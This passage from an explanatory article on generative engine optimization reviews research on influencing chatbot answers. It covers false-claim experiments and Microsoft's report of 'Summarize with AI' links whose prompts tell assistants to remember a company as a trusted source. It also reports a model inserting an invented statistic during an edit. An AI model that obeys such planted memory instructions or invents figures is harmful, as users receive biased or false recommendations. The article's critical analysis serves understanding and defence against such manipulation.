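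The best result, a 40% gain in visibility, became the trade's favorite number. It means that a page the search engine had already chosen as one of five increased its share of one answer from 20% to about 28%. It does not measure whether more people bought the product or thought better of the company.

Shares of an answer must add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by optimizing all five pages at once. With added citations, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% on average and the top page lost 30%. They suggested that GEO could help small websites compete with large ones. The percentages make the small site's gain look somewhat larger than it is, because a small share is easier to double. If the fifth page started with 7% of the answer, a 115% gain would bring it to 15%. A page ranked sixth would still get nothing, because the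 system reads only the top five.

Some of the edits are also hard to defend as honest improvements. In one example, the language model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The original passage contained no such figure, and the added text gives no source. A filter would not notice the addition because, unlike a strategic text sequence, it is ordinary prose, but it would leave readers worse informed.

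### What later measurements support

Most later studies also gave the chatbot the same pages every time. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) calls this the standard protocol and says its appeal is that it separates the effect of an edit from changes in the search results. But a paying client has to deal with those changes, and a page that the search step skips has no effect on the answer.

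The research since 2023 has narrowed the original claims considerably, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field. Its conclusions are unhelpful to vendors:

- General-purpose edits transfer poorly from one setting to another.
- The order of the pages and their relevance to the question often matter more than the edits.
- Gains can shrink when several competitors optimize at once.
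- Editing a page to appeal to the model that writes the answer can make the search step less likely to fetch it.

The survey rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one setup. It also gives only low confidence to the claim that legitimate GEO work durably makes a client easier to find across several chatbots, which is roughly what the vendors sell. Its checklist for future studies asks for a control group or random assignment before crediting GEO with extra clicks, since a company's traffic from ChatGPT can rise simply because more people use ChatGPT.

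*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tests GEO under more realistic conditions. The researchers invented 80 brands in 18 product families, rewrote their product descriptions with GEO methods, published them on the open web and observed how AI search engines ranked them. They repeated the evaluations to see how much visibility varied, and examined the effects of small price differences and product order. Using invented brands made the test cleaner because models could not have learned about them in training, but the rankings of a real client with a long public record may be harder to change. The researchers also built a checker for numbers in the rewritten descriptions, to catch the kind of invented statistic that the 2023 method could produce. It agreed with the reference labels in 90.7% of 194 cases.

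Profound's research suggests that any gain needs constant maintenance. The company told Lazarus that up to 90% of the sources cited in AI answers can change over time, and that different models rely on largely different sources. The 90% claim is vague because it gives neither a typical figure nor a time period, and the finding favors a company that sells subscriptions over one that sells a single campaign. But it is plausible, since search results change and models generate a new answer each time. If a client pays for a favorable article on one website, chatbots may stop using it within a few weeks.

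A citation can also fail to help the page's owner. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ray, a search consultant, found the company missing from 83% of the AI answers that used its list. The chatbot apparently used the page's information about the field but left out the company that published it. A company could thus pay for a page that leads chatbots to recommend its competitors, and a monitoring service that counted citations would record this as a success.

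### False claims on purpose

Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter who fooled ChatGPT and Gemini with a false claim to be a hot-dog-eating champion, had acted on a tip from Ray that companies were manipulating chatbots by publishing articles about themselves. His test took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. His page had no competition, and the article noted that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject.

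He discussed the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also written a list of fictional traffic police who were good at Hula-Hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview described one of the officers, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, as directing traffic with hoops.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title by publishing her own article about a later contest, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He suggested that his BBC article was responsible, because it repeated the claim on a much more prominent website, even though it said the claim was false. If he is right, people who respond to a smear by writing about it can strengthen it by connecting it to more pages, even when their rebuttal is accurate. But this was a single attempt, and the chatbot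 may have named Germain by chance.

Germain also found manipulation on serious subjects, including reviews of a medical product that came from a company's fake study. He cited a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category drew on a list by a company that ranked itself first. Ray later reported that citations of such lists fell 38% in Google's AI Overviews, but this does not show whether ChatGPT has improved.

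Microsoft (2026) described a different method, planting an instruction in an assistant's memory. Several assistants can store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. They also let a web link open a new conversation with a prompt already typed in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The prompt requests a summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant does so, it may favor the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click.

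Microsoft's security researchers looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts planted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that any website owner could install, including a code package called CiteMET, whose promoters describe the practice as a "growth hack".

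An instruction hidden in white text on a web page comes from a third party, and a well-designed assistant can learn to distrust it. Here the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant has more reason to follow it. A vendor's monitoring would also miss the effect, because the vendor asks questions from its own accounts and the planted instruction is in another user's account.

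Microsoft did not report how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It said that success varied between assistants, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behavior in Copilot. Its sample covers email, so it probably missed most buttons on websites. All the prompts it described were promotional, though the same kind of link could tell an assistant to remember that a certain reporter is dishonest. Users can remove planted instructions by opening the assistant's list of saved memories and deleting anything they don't recognize.

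### Search companies' rules

Google responded on 15 May 2026 by clarifying that its spam policies apply to AI answers in its search engine as well as to ordinary results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google defines spam as techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and its examples now include attempts to manipulate AI responses. The change added no new rules, but Google can act against offending websites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

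*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) draws on a Cornell Tech paper to explain why Google would struggle to apply the policy at the source. One difficulty is that the edits that worked best in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, such as adding quotations and statistics, are also what a good editor would suggest. Google therefore cannot tell from a page's wording whether its author wanted to inform readers or influence a chatbot.

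Moderators of forums and comment sections face a related problem, since a vendor can post there while posing as an ordinary customer. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that by 28 October, Google had extended its guidelines to cover a new category of spam in user-generated content.

Google's policies cover only its own search engine. A page that Google demotes is still on the web, and another company's chatbot may fetch it. Germain said Google and OpenAI both told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

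### Correcting errors and buying favor

Vendors can make a good case that they help clients correct mistakes. Chatbots make false statements about people and companies, and an accurate page that chatbots could find seems to have helped Bernklau more than his complaints did. According to TBPN Digest's *Profound raises $96M Series C at $1B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with Cadwallader, Profound's agents can look for misinformation, contact the websites it came from and publish correct information. Aggarwal and colleagues presented GEO as a way to give website owners some control over systems that use their work without asking.

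Critics reply that the same service works for clients who have nothing to correct. For example, if Tarn Audio's recall ended two years ago and chatbots describe it as current, a page with the right dates improves the answer. But if the recall is still in force, a campaign that gets chatbots to stop mentioning it leaves customers with a dangerous hearing aid. The vendor's scores would improve equally in both cases, because they measure mentions and tone. An honest correction service would also have to measure accuracy and sometimes tell a client that the criticism was true. Even Roose's small campaign coincided with chatbots leaving out earlier negative coverage of him.

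Users also can't see what a company has paid for. Search advertisements carry a label, but The Decoder pointed out that a chatbot can repeat advertising copy from a website without labeling it. Germain added that a search engine shows users whose page they are reading, while few people click the links under a chatbot's answer.

Paying doesn't guarantee a favorable answer. Clients pay the vendor, not the company that runs the chatbot, for text that the chatbot may ignore. Target and Walmart are both Profound customers, and they can't both rank first in the same answer. The survey's findings suggest that much of the spending on crowded subjects like theirs will cancel out. Money may matter least for obscure subjects, as Germain showed with one free article. Most people's names are obscure subjects, so a private person is probably easier to promote or smear than Walmart.

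### What a vendor can change

A vendor can change what a chatbot reads, and someone who uses Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" trick may change what an assistant remembers about one user. Only the developer trains the model, so a vendor cannot change its weights directly and can only publish text and hope the developer collects it for the next model. Profound says that some customers increased their visibility within weeks. That is too fast for new training, so the improvement almost certainly came from search, as did any effect of the hidden text in Roose's trial.

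Buyers can check this by asking the same questions before and after the campaign, with search on and off, as in the invented test of Ines Tarrow. They should use an account with no saved memories and a dated version of a model, whose weights stay the same. Many developers offer dated versions. If the answers improve with search off as well as on, something is wrong with the test, because the weights did not change. The most likely causes are chance, a reworded question or an undisclosed change by the developer.

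This does not show that the vendor caused the improvement, since a competitor's scandal or a change in the search engine could also help. The buyer should therefore divide the questions into two groups at random and let the vendor work on only one. Suppose Tarn's share of mentions rises from 34% to 46% for the questions the vendor worked on and from 35% to 40% for the others. The campaign's estimated effect is then about 7 points instead of 12. If each percentage is based on 2,000 answers, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. A new page about hearing aids may also affect both groups of questions, which would make the campaign look weaker than it was.

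To test a vendor's claim to have changed what models know, a buyer has to compare older and newer models, as proposed for Roose, using similar companies that ran no campaign in place of the other columnists. The buyer has to wait for a model whose training text ends after the campaign. A vendor who promises to remove a bad story from ChatGPT's training within a month is promising something that only OpenAI could do.
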